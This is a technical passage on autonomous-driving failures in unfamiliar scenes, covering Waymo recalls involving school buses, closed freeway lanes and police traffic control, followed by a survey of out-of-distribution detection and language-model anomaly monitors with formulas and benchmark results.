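Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Its explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), involves two software functions. One kept the car waiting for a bus with active signals. The other made the car move if it was blocking a priority vehicle, such as a school bus. The second function had existed for some time without causing the problem that led to the recall. Then a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

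With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Each function is sensible on its own, since a car should wait for children and should not block a bus that is ready to leave. The mistake could occur only when both functions applied at once, and the software gave priority to the wrong one.

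A green light and an officer signaling the car to stop also call for opposite actions, and the car has to give priority to the right one. But in the school-bus case, the recall report points to a change in the software, and school buses were no less familiar in September than before. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a repair that changed the order of priority so that staying stopped for the bus came first.

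Two points weaken this conclusion. The new school year had begun shortly before the release reached most of the fleet, and more buses on the road would have produced more incidents even with unchanged software. Waymo also does not say whether its engineers wrote the two functions by hand or a network learned them, and the field for the cause is blank. If the prediction method was a trained network, it could have misclassified a loading bus as waiting to leave because it lacked suitable examples.

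### Violations after the repair

The violations continued after the repair, which suggests that the conflict of priorities was not the only cause or that the repair did not work. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five violations after a letter from Waymo dated 5 November 2025. Some of those may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but later ones did not. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for tests. In a statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo mentioned collecting data on the buses' light patterns, which suggests that it was also examining how well its cars recognised the signals.

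On 12 January 2026, another car, a Waymo, passed a school bus in Austin, this time after a remote human assistant gave it a wrong answer. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to the assistant, who was in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The question suggests that the software was unsure of the signals, perhaps for lack of experience, but the car had already stopped when it sent the question. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus illegally during the same stop.

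Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another case in Austin, on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier repair was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

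Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). This may mean that later changes worked, but eight months without citations is weaker evidence here than it would normally be, because the period includes the summer holidays and violations seldom lead to citations unless a camera or police officer is nearby.

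### Closed freeway lanes

Cones, closure signs and freeway lanes are all common, but each construction zone arranges them differently. A gap between two cones may be wide enough for a car, and only the row as a whole marks the lane as closed. A system that recognises every cone may therefore still drive through the gap.

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes such entries to the cars giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway dangers "and/or" not recognising the construction zone.

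The words "and/or" join two different explanations. A car that fails to recognise an unusual arrangement of cones may lack experience of similar ones, whereas a car that recognises the zone but enters it to avoid something else has a wrong priority, much like the cars at the school bus. Outward behaviour does not show which explanation applies. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one passenger in the Bay Area said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, which could describe wavering from either cause.

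Waymo's repair improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned construction zones. Because Waymo made these changes together, even complete success would not have shown whether the cars had failed to recognize construction zones or had given them too little weight.

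Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, but between 1 October and 6 November its cars drove in closed lanes in eight incidents. Three more followed on 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the documents for a new recall, 26E086, which contain these figures. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. None of the incidents led to a collision or injury, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. At the end of November it was still working on a software repair.

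Lack of experience could explain the recurrence, since a system that learned from several closures could still fail at a new arrangement. The problem would probably also have recurred if the first repair had missed the real fault.

### Passing a police traffic break

In one of the November incidents, a Waymo tried to overtake a police car that was holding traffic back in a manoeuvre known as a traffic break or rolling roadblock. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more police cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all lanes so that nobody can pass. This gives crews time to clear debris or an accident further ahead. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that way too.

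A slow vehicle, flashing police lights and an empty shoulder are all familiar. The police car's movement is unusual, and it means the driver must not overtake where doing so would ordinarily be fine. Hogan had not heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car the first time. A person without direct experience of the manoeuvre can still tell what the police are trying to do.

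The case looks like a confident error on an unseen combination, but the available facts don't establish this. Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for some time, so its training data may well have contained traffic breaks. According to the recall report, the June repair improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on an otherwise normal stretch of freeway, where that improvement would not necessarily have applied.

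### When the directing officer disappears

The closest real counterpart to the example of the officer halting traffic at a junction is a recall that Waymo filed on the same day as 26E086. It concerns junctions where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had been obeying an officer until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

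The car had evidently recognised the officer and followed the directions, unlike the driving network in Case A, which ignores hand signals. The difficulty arose when the signal still applied but was no longer visible. A human driver remembers that an officer is directing traffic and waits for the view to clear.

The public account of the collision is consistent with at least three faults, each of which needs a different repair. The training data may have included hidden pedestrians and visible officers but few officers who disappeared behind a passing vehicle, in which case more such scenes would help. The controller may have received too short a history, like the kitchen robot that turned from the light switch to the knob. More examples would not help then, because the controller's inputs would no longer contain the officer's last signal. Or the software may have had a rule that restored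 the junction's normal priorities as soon as the software lost track of the officer, much as Uber's software dropped a pedestrian's earlier positions.

### What incident records can prove

The published records of these cases show that a system failed in a particular scene, and the most detailed ones also show what the software computed at each moment. None shows that a particular combination was missing from the training data, so missing experience is an inferred cause. The inference is most plausible for the towed pickup, where the scene was odd and two cars made the same error. It is weakest for the school buses, where Waymo identified a software change and the fix was a new order of priority.

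An unusual scene is weak evidence by itself, because almost any accident is unusual if the description is detailed enough. Even a large data set lacks most combinations of driving factors, so a car constantly meets new ones, and it handles nearly all of them. To argue that unfamiliarity caused a failure, one would have to show that cars fail more often in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones:

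failure rate in unfamiliar scenes = failures in unfamiliar scenes / all unfamiliar scenes

Incident records alone can't give the rate at which cars fail when they meet unfamiliar combinations. The records include only some of the failures, and they don't show the total number of encounters, because nobody files a report when a car passes a strangely towed vehicle safely.

The count of failures is incomplete too. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, which may explain why so many reports come from there. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the known cases are probably a small fraction of the total, because buses in many other places lack such cameras. Publicity also affects which failures become known. NHTSA opened its first investigation after a media report about the bus in Atlanta, and it inferred from Waymo's mileage that similar incidents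 had probably happened before.

Selection can also make the cars look worse than they are. Waymo's chief safety officer told The Robot Report that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and Rivers cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Both comparisons come from Waymo, and their accuracy depends on how well the human figures match the roads, times and types of crash in its own data. They also cover only crashes, so they leave out cases where a car passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. Waymo reported no collisions from either problem in the recalls.

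A low overall failure rate can also hide a high rate in one type of scene. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the school-bus defect, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, so they received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If, for illustration, a car met a loading school bus once every 10,000 miles, that would be about one citation per 120 buses. The true failure rate would be higher, since some violations led to no citation.

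Crash counts also gave little warning before the Tempe crash. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. In one of the other four, an Uber car had struck a bent bollard that was partly in its lane, another familiar object in an unfamiliar position.

Companies have the sensor recordings and the training data, so they could add the missing scenes, retrain the same network and replay the incident. Uber's replay of the Tempe recording came close to this test, but the newer software differed in too many other ways.

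## Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Replaying a recording after an accident can show that a network lacked some experience, but a controller on the road needs the warning before it acts. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is meant to provide that warning. A program computes the score from the current input, or from the network's internal response to it, and a higher score means the input is less like the training data. The score only ranks inputs by how unfamiliar they are and doesn't indicate what the controller should do.

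### A network that redrew the road

One of the earliest neural controllers had such a score. In the early 1990s, a network called ALVINN steered a Carnegie Mellon University test vehicle using 30-by-32-pixel camera images. It learned from several hundred images taken while a person drove for about three minutes. Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* describes training this kind of network to output a copy of its input image as well as a steering direction.

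The network was an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then restores it. It had far fewer internal units than the image had pixels, so it could not pass the image through unchanged. Training made it use those units for features that appeared often, such as road edges and lane markings. When an image contained other features, the network copied it poorly.

If I is the image and R the network's copy, the score is

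reconstruction error = 1 − ρ(I, R), with ρ(I, R) = (mean of I × R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I × σ_R),

where σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of the pixel values. The correlation ρ ignores overall differences in brightness and contrast between the image and its copy, which can occur on a familiar road too.

Pomerleau tested the score on a quarter mile of road that began as a single lane and became a two-lane street. The reconstruction error rose and fell with the steering error, with a correlation of 0.92. At a fork and on the two-lane stretch, neither of which resembled the training images, the network reconstructed the image poorly and steered wrongly. Pomerleau took the poor reconstruction as a sign that "the network is confused".

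The vehicle drove faster when the reconstruction was better. It could also run several networks at once, each trained for one type of road, and follow the one with the lowest reconstruction error. It drove this way on roads with one, two and four lanes at up to 30 mph. High errors from all the networks would show that none of them suited the road.

Later robots combined the same idea with deep networks. *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes a robot that steered by camera and moved 50% faster in familiar surroundings than a cautious baseline controller. When an autoencoder indicated that the surroundings were new, the robot went back to the cautious behaviour. *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving network with a built-in autoencoder to detect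 situations for which the network had too little training.

Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the small number of internal units and the narrow range of training. A larger autoencoder may reconstruct unfamiliar images well, and its low error then fails to distinguish them from familiar ones. This is a particular problem for unseen combinations. An autoencoder that reconstructs each part of a scene separately can reproduce a green light and an officer signaling traffic to stop equally well whether or not the two appeared together in training.

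The two picture-drawing networks of Wiedemer and colleagues suggest how large the effect could be. If each were used as the second half of an autoencoder, the conventional network would produce a large error on a new pairing, and the one that drew each figure separately would not. The better a network recombines familiar parts, the less reliably its reconstruction error indicates that a combination is new.

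### Confidence and energy

The cheapest scores use only the network's final outputs, one number z for each possible answer. The softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

The score is 1 minus the largest probability. It needs no access to the training data and almost no extra computation, but it misses every confident error, such as the one in Case A.

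Softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs. A network that outputs 5 for "go" and 1 for "stop" is 98% confident, and so is one that outputs 10 and 6. The energy score keeps the overall size of the outputs:

energy = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

The energies of the two examples are −5.02 and −10.02. An input with higher energy counts as less familiar, because networks tend to produce larger outputs for inputs like those in training. But if an unseen combination produces the same outputs as a familiar scene, it gets the same energy and confidence as that scene. Both scores also require a list of possible answers, which a controller that outputs a single steering angle does not have.

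### Distance from the training data

Other methods use the numbers computed inside the network, called its features. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation of each internal unit's output for every class in the training data. A new input gets a vote from each unit whose output lies within about two standard deviations of the mean for the predicted class. An input with too few votes counts as unfamiliar.

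This check is fast, but it ignores how the units vary together. Hashemi and colleagues suggest the Mahalanobis distance as the next step. It is

d(x) = √[(φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)],

where φ(x) is the list of features, μ their mean in the training data and Σ their covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. For a classifier, the usual method computes the distance to the mean of each class and takes the smallest.

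A small example shows what separate checks miss. Two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The inputs to compare are (2, 2) and (2, −2). In both, each feature is exactly two standard deviations from its mean, so a check of one feature at a time treats them alike. The ordinary straight-line distance from the mean is also the same for both, at 2.83. For these two features, the Mahalanobis formula becomes

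d² = (x₁² + x₂² − 2 × 0.9 × x₁ × x₂) / (1 − 0.9²).

For (2, 2), this gives 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.21, a distance of about 2.05. For (2, −2), it gives 15.2 / 0.19 = 80, a distance of about 8.94. Two high values together are fairly ordinary, but a high value with a low one is extremely unusual. A box around the training data would not reveal this either, because a box from −2 to 2 in both directions includes (2, −2) even if no example lies near it.

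The same calculation works for the junction. Suppose the features record only whether the light is green and whether an officer signals halt, each as 1 or 0. If training contains a green light alone, a red light alone and a red light with a halt signal, all equally often, each of these scenes is 1.41 from the mean. A green light with a halt signal is twice as far away, at 2.83. A simple formula can therefore be used to detect the missing combination if the features include both signals.

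However, the covariance matrix describes only pairs of features. Suppose three features can each be +1 or −1, and training contains only the four combinations whose product is +1, in equal numbers. Every pair of values then occurs equally often, and the correlations are all zero. All eight combinations have the same distance, 1.73, so the distance doesn't distinguish the four that never occurred from the four that did.

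The nearest-neighbour score can tell them apart. It is the distance from the input's features to the closest training example, or to the k-th closest:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x₍ₖ₎)‖.

In this example, the nearest training example is at distance 0 for a combination seen in training and at distance 2 for a new one. Real networks have hundreds of features, which can hide this difference. If 500 other features each have variance 1 and vary independently, the squared distance between two typical examples is about 1,000. A difference of 2 in one more feature adds only 4, which raises the distance from 31.6 to 31.7.

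### Likelihood under a density model

A density model estimates the probability density p(x) of every possible input. The score is

s(x) = −log p(x).

Measuring unfamiliarity by an input's probability p under the training distribution would be ideal for combinations outside the distribution's support, whose true probability is zero. But the model has to estimate p from examples, and its estimate can be badly wrong for inputs unlike those examples. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained density models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). The models gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

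They traced this largely to the pixel values. The house numbers have a similar average colour to the training photographs but vary less around it. A simplified model shows how this raises their likelihood. Suppose the model treats the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture as independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of a picture is then −½ times the sum of its squared values, which is about −1,536 for a typical training picture and −384 for one whose values vary half as much. The flatter picture therefore has a much higher likelihood, and a uniform grey picture has the highest of all, although almost no picture drawn from this model would look like that.

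A density model can also miss unseen combinations for the same reason that separate checks do. In the three equally frequent junction scenes, the light is green a third of the time and an officer signals halt a third of the time. A model that treats the two as independent multiplies these figures and gives the missing scene, in which both occur, a probability of 11%, which is too high to flag it as unfamiliar.

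### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different starting values or on different samples of the data. On familiar inputs, training pushes them all towards the same answer. On other inputs they may differ, and the amount of disagreement can serve as a score:

disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

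where H is again entropy. If one network gives "go" a probability of 98% and another gives it 2%, their average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network by itself has an entropy of 0.14 bits, so the disagreement is 0.86 bits. If both give 50%, the disagreement is 0, because the two networks agree that the scene is ambiguous. For steering angles, the variance of the networks' outputs does the same job.

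Running many networks takes a lot of computation. Dropout is a less demanding substitute that runs one network several times, with different internal units switched off at random each time. Lütjens, Everett and How combined dropout with networks trained on different samples of the data so that a robot could account for uncertainty when navigating around pedestrians.

The method fails when all the networks rely on the same shortcut. At the junction, they would all learn that green means "go" and give the same wrong answer. Different starting values may not prevent this. In the term c × g × h described earlier, c keeps its starting value. If c starts between −1 and 1 in every network and the rest of the score is +4, the probability of "go" ranges from 95% to 99%. Only a network that started with c below −4 would answer "stop".

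### Imitating a random network

Random network distillation measures novelty with two extra networks. The target network g has random weights and never changes. The predictor network f learns to imitate the target's output on familiar inputs. The score is the predictor's error:

s(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖.

The target's output is arbitrary, but the predictor needs experience with each kind of input to learn to match it. A large error therefore suggests that the predictor lacks experience with that kind of input.

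Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, applied this to robot controllers. Both networks took features from the controller's own image encoder, which the researchers left unchanged, so they could train the predictor on only 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one. The tasks included stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair, and some runs had unfamiliar conditions, such as blocks of a new size.

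The table shows how well different scores separated runs that would fail from runs that would succeed, averaged over five tasks. Accuracy gives equal weight to failures and successes, so guessing would score 50%. Warning time is a share of the maximum run length, measured in the failed runs that the score identified.

| Score | Accuracy | Time of first warning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to clusters of training features | 61% | 9% |
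| Density model of the features | 69% | 35% |
| Random network distillation | 67% | 18% |

Random network distillation was about as accurate as the density model and gave warnings much earlier. The clustering score gave warnings earlier still, but mainly because it gave them so often that only 24% of successful runs passed without one. Results also varied by task. Random network distillation reached 80% accuracy for pushing a chair but only 55% for pushing a T-shaped block.

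It typically fails when the predictor generalises too well. Suppose the predictor handles an unseen pair by adding what it learned about each part, as Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory describes. Its error on the green light with a halt signal then equals the interaction between the two signals in the target network. If the random weights happen to make this interaction weak, the score stays low.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

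Robot experiments also show that an unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure. Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot that has learned to stack cubes and then receives either a larger cube or a ball. A score based on appearance may flag both, although the robot can probably stack the larger cube. The article calls the underlying assumption that "everything new is dangerous" too limiting. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so a picture of anything else is clearly outside its task. A controller has no such list, so somebody has to decide which whole situations count as new.

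Scores based on the controller's intended actions may predict failure better. Römer and colleagues drew many possible action sequences from the controller for the same observation. These plans can differ widely even when all of them are good. In one task, for example, the robot may stack three blocks in any of six arrangements. So they divided the range of each movement into bins and measured the entropy of the distribution across them. The score is low when the plans form a few tight clusters and high when they are scattered. It was 74% accurate, better than any of the three scores in the table, although it would also miss a confident error.

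### When the features leave out the relation

Most of these scores depend on the network's features, φ. A score computed from φ alone cannot use information that the features have lost, so it is the same for any two scenes x and x′ with φ(x) = φ(x′).

In Case A, the halt signal never changes the right answer during training, so the network can learn to answer correctly without keeping the signal in the layers that lead to its decision. If its last features record only the light, they are the same for a green light with a halting officer as for a green light at an empty junction. The Mahalanobis distance doubled in the earlier calculation because the features there included the officer. Here it would not change, and neither would the distance to the nearest neighbour or the error of a predictor network that received these features.

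Earlier layers may still contain the missing information, but no single layer is always best. When Hashemi and colleagues trained a network on some handwritten digits and tested it on others, monitoring the fifth layer caught 44.6% of the new digits, while monitoring the eighth caught 73.5% with slightly fewer false alarms. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found that early layers worked best for some medical images, while late layers were more useful for everyday photographs.

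The paper's own method, PRISM, joins features from early, middle and late layers into one long list. It finds the 512 directions in which these features vary most in the training data. The score is the Mahalanobis distance within those directions multiplied by the squared length of whatever lies outside them. This squared length is a kind of reconstruction error, since it measures how much of the input those directions do not capture.

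PRISM keeps more information than a method that uses one layer, but it averages each layer's features over the whole picture, which removes much of the information about where things are. Two scenes with the same parts in different places can have similar averages, even when the positions of those parts determine what a driver should do.

### No detector for every kind of shift

A better formula or richer features cannot solve the problem in general. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove that, in several broad settings, a detector that learns only from normal data cannot approach the best possible performance for every kind of unfamiliar input it might later meet. One difficulty arises when the same input can come from either the normal or the unfamiliar data.

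In the junction example, suppose the recordings from two cities are identical and neither shows an officer signalling halt at a green light. In one city the scene is normal, and the recording cars missed it by chance. In the other it occurs only when something has gone wrong. A detector trained on these recordings must treat the scene the same way in both cities, so it is wrong in one of them.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, some of which can hold in practice. Detectors can therefore still be useful, but each one relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from normal ones, and it can fail when that assumption is wrong.

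In Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of 23 methods, the same method could do well on one task and badly on another. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Energy achieved 94.1% on industrial images of food but 32.9% on video from inside the body, where it usually rated the unfamiliar images as more normal than the familiar ones. A method that combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers averaged 98.4% on three medical tasks and 54.4% on everyday photographs, even though it had used examples of unfamiliar images to set its weights.

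### Near and distant inputs in recent tests

PRISM had the best average AUROC in this comparison, at 93.9%, ahead of 89.1% for an improved version of the Mahalanobis distance. The average combines very different results for inputs close to the training data and distant ones. The table gives the AUROC in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, or on the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100. The near inputs are photographs of other objects, and the distant ones are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

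| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, distant | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.9 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 91.1 | 81.1 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.8 | 58.8 | 69.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.8 | 93.2 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| PRISM | 89.2 | 95.1 | 74.1 | 88.5 |

PRISM does best on the distant inputs in both cases. On the near inputs for CIFAR-100, it does worse than plain softmax confidence, the oldest and simplest score in the table. The pattern is similar for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where PRISM's AUROC averaged 90.0% but was only 68.8% on a set of classes chosen for their similarity to the training classes. When set to accept 95% of normal images, PRISM also accepted 82.7% of the images from that set. A method that used only late features did better there, with an AUROC of 75.5%.

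Greater distance does not always make detection easier. For the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell to 81.4% on industrial images, which are unrelated to animals or vehicles. The gap in detection difficulty between near and distant inputs also comes partly from how the two groups are defined. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the standard ImageNet test sorts its image sets into near and far by how hard they are to detect, not strictly by how similar their content is.

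A more serious limitation for unseen combinations is that these tests still rely mostly on new classes of object. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) defines even near inputs as belonging to classes absent from training, and Valdenegro-Toro suggests making a test from a single collection by leaving out one or more whole classes. A high score on such tests gives little reason to expect a warning at the junction, where every object is familiar.

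### Familiar parts in the wrong arrangement

In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on objects made of familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement, such as a cup with its handle on the inside. One test used generated images of objects with a part in an impossible position. The other regrouped ImageNet photographs so that the normal and unfamiliar classes had similar parts in different arrangements.

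All the detectors used CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. The paper's own method, CoOD, first lists the typical parts of each object and locates them in the picture. One of its scores measures whether each part looks right. To compute another, CoOD matches the parts to those in normal reference pictures and tries to line them up with a single transformation, such as a shift or rotation. If they still don't fit, the arrangement is probably wrong. The table shows the AUROC in percent.

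| Score | Regrouped photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-type confidence | 68.8 | 54.5 |
| Energy | 65.5 | 59.1 |
| Energy combined with unusual feature directions | 55.6 | 76.3 |
| CoOD, fast version | 64.6 | 81.1 |
| CoOD, full version | 75.4 | 94.2 |

Confidence and energy were only slightly better than chance on the generated pictures. The full version of CoOD did much better, which supports the idea that a detector needs to represent the relation between parts explicitly. But the fast version, which does not locate the parts in the picture, reached 81.1%. Some of CoOD's success on generated pictures may therefore come from how they look rather than where the parts are. On the regrouped photographs, which don't have this problem, the full version beat softmax-type confidence by less than seven points.

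CoOD is also slow. It processed 1.5 images per second on the researchers' computer, compared with 89 for the confidence score. At CoOD's rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 9 metres between images.

These tests still do not isolate the effect of missing experience, because CLIP is pretrained and the researchers did not withhold any arrangement from its training. None of the sets of unfamiliar images in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison came from withholding combinations either.

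The image collections that Camposampiero and colleagues used would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train a network without certain combinations, then compare its OOD scores on those combinations with its scores on new pictures of combinations it had seen. They would also know which pictures the network got wrong, so they could check whether high scores identify the combinations that cause errors or just the new ones.

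## Recognising scenes whose parts are all normal

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, has disengaged because of inactive traffic lights carried by a truck. Tesla cars have also braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) uses both cases to illustrate the semantic anomaly, a scene in which familiar elements are related in an abnormal way.

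The object detector is arguably right in both scenes. The object on the truck is a traffic light, and the billboard does show a stop sign. Common driving datasets don't distinguish working traffic lights from those a driver should ignore. The planner's rule, to obey lights and stop signs, is also sound. The mistake arises because the detector sends the planner the label "traffic light" without indicating that the light is cargo. Even a perfect measure of the detector's uncertainty might not reveal the problem.

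Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, give a formal definition:

A(image) = 1 if R(oᵢ, oⱼ) ∉ C for some pair of objects oᵢ and oⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

When a truck is carrying a traffic light, both objects are normal in traffic, but the relation between them is not. Such scenes are difficult to recognise because nobody can list every relation that is normal in traffic.

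A semantic anomaly is a scene people would find abnormal, whereas an unseen combination is one missing from a particular network's training data. The truck with the lights is probably both. An officer signalling drivers to stop at a green light is new to the driving network but lawful, so a monitor that checks only for abnormal scenes might classify it as normal.

### From picture to list to verdict

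Elhafsi and colleagues used a large language model as a stand-in for C. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Twice a second, an object detector called OWL-ViT searches the camera image for phrases from a prepared vocabulary, which pairs objects with places, such as "near the road".
2. A program puts the phrases it finds into a list.
3. The list goes into a fixed prompt with worked examples. In one, a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that a car could mistake for a green light.
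4. The language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, considers for each object whether it is common, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. It then labels the whole scene normal or anomalous.

The researchers tested the monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car controlled by hand-written rules. Some scenes contained billboards with stop signs, trucks carrying traffic lights, or strange objects such as an elephant in the next lane. Others were ordinary junctions. The table compares the monitor with two scores computed from an object detector: SCOD, which estimates the detector's epistemic uncertainty, and the Mahalanobis distance of the detector's features.

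| | Language model | SCOD | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictured stop signs detected | 94% | 13% | 31% |
| Traffic lights on trucks detected | 84% | 63% | 47% |
| Strange objects detected | 100% | 7% | 67% |
| False alarms | 22% | 7% | 21% |

An anomaly counted as detected if the monitor raised at least one alarm while the anomaly was in view, so frequent false alarms could have produced some detections by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain most of them, because in the scenes with anomalies, the Mahalanobis distance gave false alarms three times as often as the language model (37% against 12%) but detected only about half as many anomalies.

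The false alarms alone would have made this monitor impractical. At two checks a second, a 22% false alarm rate means one every 2.3 seconds on average. In the ordinary scenes with traffic lights, the rate was 46%.

The language model was also poor at catching the object detector's mistakes in ordinary scenes, a task that suits the other scores. It raised an alarm in 9% of these cases, compared with 80% for SCOD, with similar rates of false alarms. The language model received only the detector's list of objects, so it had no independent information about the road.

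### Agreement with people, but not with the robot

In a second experiment, a neural network controlled a robot arm. It had learned many tabletop tasks from demonstrations and had to put coloured blocks into bowls. The researchers added an object to the table in 500 runs. The object resembled a block or bowl in half of these runs and looked quite different in the rest. One of the similar objects was a spatula with a square purple head, placed beside purple blocks.

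The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the other objects. An autoencoder flagged 51% and 24%. People flagged every lookalike and nothing else, so the language model's results were much closer to theirs than the autoencoder's were.

The language model's alarms were close to useless for predicting which runs would fail. Across both groups, the robot failed in 250 runs and succeeded in 250. The model had raised an alarm in 130 of the failures (52%) and 125 of the successes (50%). The robot sometimes mistook a lookalike for a block, but it also reached repeatedly for empty parts of the table, and it failed in about 30% of runs without any added object. General knowledge helps to predict mistakes that make sense to people, but a network can also fail in ways that people would find hard to understand.

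### A fast check before a slow one

Asking a large language model about every image takes too long for a moving vehicle. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the work into two stages.

The first stage turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. A program compares this embedding with stored ones from scenes in which the robot worked reliably, and raises an alarm if even the closest are too far away. This works like the nearest-neighbour score, except that the features come from a language model. The embedding of "traffic light on a truck" can therefore differ from that of a list containing a traffic light and a truck.

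The second stage starts only after an alarm. A larger language model then determines whether the oddity matters and, if so, selects a safe action. While the model runs, the vehicle follows a path from which it can still carry out any of several safe plans, which usually means slowing down.

On a computer small enough for a drone to carry, object detection took 0.025 seconds and the embedding 0.028 seconds, so the first stage could run almost 19 times a second. Answers over the internet took 3.1 seconds on average from GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds from GPT-4. In a simulation that allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer, a delivery drone always reached the landing place the language model had chosen. A planner that kept safe plans open but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that looked for a safe plan only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. The drone's guarantee holds only if the answer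 arrives within the allotted time.

The fast stage was sometimes also more accurate. In written scenarios, embeddings detected anomalies more accurately than GPT-4 once the stored scenes covered enough of the normal objects. In the CARLA scenes, embeddings from a model with 7 billion parameters detected 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms, and GPT-4 detected 74% with 19% false alarms. This comparison favours the smaller model, because it received correct lists of objects, while GPT-4 used lists from OWL-ViT. The stored scenes also helped the smaller model by showing what was normal for this particular car.

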